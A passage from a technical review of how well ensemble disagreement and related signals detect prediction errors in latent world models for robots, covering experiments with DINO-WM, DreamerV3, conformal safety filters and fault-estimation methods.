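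Under normal conditions, one-step disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the block's position. Disagreement was higher on a step from the quarter with the largest errors than on another step 80% of the time. In planning mode, the correlation fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by step 15. Pooling all the steps gives a higher correlation, but the step count then ranks the errors just as well. On Singh's four-legged robot, disagreement had ranked errors better than the step count did.

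The attractor did not appear in DINO-WM. Disagreement rose roughly linearly over 50 steps, so it tracked the overall growth in error but was poor at identifying which rollouts had gone wrong.

In the main experiment, Khan and Šiljak changed the environment partway through each of 200 rollouts and compared it with an otherwise identical rollout without the change. All predictions were one step ahead, in monitoring mode. The table shows how many times larger each quantity became.

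| Change | Error in the block's position | Observed prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Contact friction raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Block shoved by 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

The observed prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and the frame that arrived, rose after all three changes. Disagreement fell on the slippery floor and barely changed after the other two. The figures for the shove come from the moment it happened, before the ensemble's input could reflect it. Two steps later, with the displaced block in view, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal level. A change in lighting that didn't affect the physics raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal, more than any other change did.

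An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts, went off in only 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor. Disagreement normally rises with the block's motion, and the block moved almost twice as far on the slippery floor, so differences in motion don't explain the result. When Khan and Šiljak grouped steps by how far the block moved, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in every group.

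### Why the members agree

For example, suppose a three-member ensemble is trained on a floor where a block stops as soon as the pusher stops touching it. If the block slides 10 pixels per step after contact ends on a new floor, all three members still predict that it stays still. Each is wrong by 10 pixels, but their disagreement is close to zero.

The features might not have shown that the block was sliding, or the predictor might not have used that information. Khan and Šiljak first trained a classifier to distinguish the slippery floor from the normal one using the same three frames that the predictor receives. It scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, so the features carried at least some of the information.

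They then replaced the two older frames with copies of the current one, which removes all visible motion. On the slippery floor, this lowered the prediction error of the released DINO-WM model by 2.5% and raised the members' errors by 2% to 3%. Replacing the older frames with a different scene raised errors by 6% to 65%. The predictor therefore uses the content of the earlier frames but almost ignores the block's motion between them.

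Its training did little to discourage this, because with one friction setting and a block that moves only when pushed, the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because none of its members would represent the block's response. They instead propose predictors that infer the dynamics from recent motion.

Khan and Šiljak's argument is strongest for ensemble members that differ only in their data or starting weights. Adding a different fixed random function to each member, which gives it its own prior, might work better. That function would respond to motion even if the trained part ignored it, and training would cancel its effect only for the kinds of motion in the data. Khan and Šiljak list this as a test still to run. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) attributes the failure of a planning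 score that included disagreement partly to ensemble collapse, and recommends separate optimisers and different episodes for each member.

The experiment covers only one task and one encoder. The ensemble members were trained for about 5% as many steps as the released model, and their error on held-out data was more than twice as large. Comparing each rollout with its unchanged twin cancels a constant shift in disagreement, and the released model also ignored motion, but one model isn't enough to tell how a fully trained ensemble would disagree. In the monitoring tests, the probe was off by 4.8 pixels, while the block error was only 7.9 pixels. Correcting for the probe's bias raised the slippery-floor error to 3.04 times normal.

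Some of this weakness probably also applies to state-based ensembles, since members trained with one friction value can all mispredict motion under another. But a state-based model receives the block's velocity directly, so a block moving with nothing touching it would be an unfamiliar input and might make the members disagree.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a similar failure in a DreamerV3 model, which uses an RSSM. They trained it on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe, a safety filter that treats states with high ensemble disagreement as unsafe, stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. Disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it.

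### An audit of several models

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared several latent models on the simulated cheetah. The one closest to Khan and Šiljak's ensemble used five predictors that shared a frozen image encoder but had different starting weights. When a task policy chose the actions, the predictors' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error in the predicted features. With random actions, the correlation was 0.03, no better than chance. It also weakened for starting situations further from the training data.

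One possible remedy is to combine the disagreement score with a measure of distance from the training data. This raised the rank correlation by 0.024 on the five predictors. Vakalis then applied the combined score, without further changes, to other latent models, with three training runs of each.

| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance combined | 0.756 | 0.388 |
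| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The combined score was slightly but reliably worse on both, so a correction that helps one model may harm another. Vakalis recommends ranking errors by disagreement by default, but only near the training data. The tests on the other two models pooled conditions at several distances from the data, which may have raised the correlations if errors and disagreement were both larger in the harder conditions.

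Disagreement that tracks feature error may also fail to track the errors that matter for the task. Vakalis tested how well LeWorldModel predicted the effect of a changed action on the cheetah's speed five steps later. The predicted change in the features as a whole pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one (cosine similarity 0.85 to 0.89). But the part that determines speed was nearly perpendicular to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, so the model did worse than predicting no effect. The five predictors with the frozen encoder did not fail this badly, but they underestimated the effects of actions. Khan and Šiljak likewise found that disagreement ranked errors in the features far better than errors in the block's position.

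### Policies that gain from filtering

Weak error estimates can still improve a policy. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds five small networks to DreamerV3, each predicting the encoding of the next image. The method uses the variance between these predictions to reward exploration of uncertain states and to filter imagined rollouts.

The filter keeps a running mean and standard deviation of disagreement for each step of the rollout. It flags a state if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that step, and discards the rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. Comparing states at the same depth matters because disagreement rose with depth on all four benchmarks. A single cut-off for all depths gave worse results.

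On a simulated highway, the agent earned an average reward of 476 after 100,000 steps, compared with 375 for DreamerV3. It drove farther, but its crashes were more severe. On six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, its average return was 608, compared with 457 for DreamerV3, and it had the best score on four of five Atari games. Liu and colleagues chose the control tasks and games partly because DreamerV3 did poorly on them, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. On the highway, the exploration reward and the filter each improved on DreamerV3 when used alone, and using both worked best. Bootstrapping the ensemble members made no clear difference, and using more than five members added little.

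Liu and colleagues never compared disagreement with the true prediction error, so these gains don't contradict the tests that found a weak relationship. A filter only needs to discard rollouts that are worse than average. Suppose disagreement and error are normally distributed at a given depth. States with disagreement more than two standard deviations above average would then have errors about 1.4 standard deviations above average if the rank correlation were 0.56, and about half a standard deviation above if it were 0.22. Even the weaker correlation may be enough to improve the training data, although it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular action is safe.

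Exploration tolerates errors in disagreement better still. If disagreement is wrongly high, the agent wastes some steps, but the new data correct the ensemble. This may be why Plan2Explore's approach has lasted, although false agreement can still keep an agent away from states it should visit.

### Measuring the error after each step

Once a robot has acted, it can compare the new image with its prediction. Khan and Šiljak found that this prediction error rose after the physical changes that disagreement missed. Cao and Bansal built a safety filter that uses this comparison. At each step, the filter calculates the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new image. It then draws a ball around the next prediction, finds the least safe state in the ball, and hands control to a backup policy if that state is too dangerous.

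The radius of the ball comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that adjusts a threshold until a chosen share of errors exceeds it. In the experiments the target share was 20%, so the method first aims for about the 80th percentile of past errors. If the next error exceeds the radius, the filter moves to the 84th percentile, and otherwise to the 79th. These steps balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. The radius is also capped, using recorded trajectories, so that the filter doesn't consider meaningless latent states. It starts at this cap because the filter has no past errors yet, and adapts as they accumulate.

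The guarantee is weaker than its name may suggest. Without the cap, the share of errors outside the ball after 100 steps is certain to be within 17 percentage points of the 20% target. With the cap and the physical robot's settings, the theorem gives only a 75% probability that the share is at most 62%. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble the recorded ones, but the filter's interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal state that the method has no formal safety guarantee.

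Disagreement worked well in practice. In the car experiment, the error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle. The researchers also replayed recorded trajectories under three conditions on a physical arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. UNISafe rescued many of the failing throws when the arm jerked the dustpan suddenly, because the ensemble had not been trained on such an action. It did much worse when the model received outdated images, but it still rescued many throws, twice as many as the best alternative. Disagreement can also make the filter too cautious. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the model no longer matched the environment, but it often stalled without finishing the task.

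The size of a prediction error doesn't identify its cause. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Uncertain Is My Action?* that the error combines the effects of changes in the robot with the model's ordinary mistakes. If a motor weakens, for example, the robot moves less, so the model's errors may shrink despite the fault. Their method, ACTUS, considers specific faults, such as commands that are rotated or too weak. For each one, it calculates how a small amount of that fault would change the model's prediction, and keeps only the part of the observed error that lies in those directions.

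ACTUS can then estimate the fault and reverse it in later commands without retraining the model. On Push-T with distorted commands, success rose from 65% to 86%, and on a harder task with a cube it rose from 38% to 43%. On a real arm with an offset at the base joint, the error in reaching a target fell from 36 millimetres to between 3 and 5. The method covers only distortions of the commands, so it would probably not identify a slippery floor.

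All of these methods measure the error only after the action. They can protect a robot while it operates, but they can't flag unreliable imagined rollouts in Dreamer or a planner, because an imagined step has no real image to compare against.

### Warnings before the robot acts

Inconsistency between a model and its value function can signal epistemic uncertainty without a real image or extra ensemble members. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) compares several estimates of a state's value that use different numbers of imagined steps, as STEVE's candidate targets do. If three estimates are 10, 12 and 13, the inconsistency is their standard deviation, about 1.2. An agent can use it to detect unfamiliar states or to change how it selects actions.

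A value function trained inside a wrong model may agree with that model and so fail to reveal its error. Cao and Bansal tested a related signal, the gap between a value estimate and its one-step target. When a car entered a slippery zone, the gap stayed at zero for several steps because the estimate and the target came from the same mistaken dynamics. They did not test the multi-step version, but it has the same weakness.

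Another approach is to train a separate network on the model's mistakes. In *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) run a frozen latent model on recorded actions and train a network to predict, from the model's prediction, where points on an object ended up. The output is a heatmap of possible locations. In one example, two grasps had almost identical predicted coordinates, but the heatmaps gave a 99.7% chance of lifting the block with one and 62% with the other.

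The planner ranks actions by how much their heatmaps overlap with the goal. In a block-lifting task, this succeeded in 86.3% of episodes, compared with 73.5% when a planner used only the peak of each heatmap and 59.8% when it used only predicted coordinates. Because the network learns from real outcomes, its heatmaps, like the learned variance in PETS, can include errors that every member of an ensemble would share. The heatmaps still depend on recorded data, so a new kind of floor would probably make them wrong too.

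In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks. They developed three signals that accurately predict where the model will fail, and concluded that the failures come from gaps in the data. That conclusion fits the sharp drop Vakalis found between familiar and random actions. The slippery floor is a harder case, because the states and actions may look familiar even though their consequences have changed. Hansen and Wang also used their signals to decide which data to collect, much as Plan2Explore uses disagreement, and adapted the model to new environments with as few as 50 real trajectories.
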